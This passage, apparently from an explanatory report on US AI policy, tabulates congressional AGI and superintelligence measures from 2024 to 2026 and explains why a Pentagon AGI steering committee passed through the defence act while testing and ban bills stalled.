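| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Prepare, by defining AGI and studying its risks | Advice to committees |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Prepare, by reviewing models that could cause catastrophes | Expired in January 2025 |
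| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Prepare, by testing models and planning for superintelligence | In committee |
| Defence act, section 1535, December 2025 | Prepare, by forecasting AGI and planning for it | Law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Prohibit | Introduced |
| Human Control Over AI Act, September 2026 | Prohibit self-improving models for now | Announced |

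The steering committee passed partly because it was in the defence authorisation act. Congress passes one every year, so members with modest proposals try to attach them to it. The committee also costs little and restricts no company, so hardly anyone had a reason to object. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have had to pass the Senate on its own, against opposition from companies that did not want to hand over their model weights.

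Most members also have more ordinary concerns about AI. The law firm Steptoe's August list, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), includes bills about fraudulent online advertisements and copyrighted works in training data. A senator can explain either issue to voters without persuading them that AGI is possible.

Procedure is a weaker explanation for the lack of any serious bill to pursue AGI. The defence act could have included an AGI programme as easily as a committee, and the Commission had given members a recommendation they could use. Some members may have thought that private companies were already doing the work. But when lawmakers have raised AGI themselves, both Democrats and Republicans such as Hawley have mostly wanted to understand, restrain or stop it.

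Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. A ban would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and he has called fears of an existential crisis a hoax. The Pentagon committee's report is also due in January 2027.
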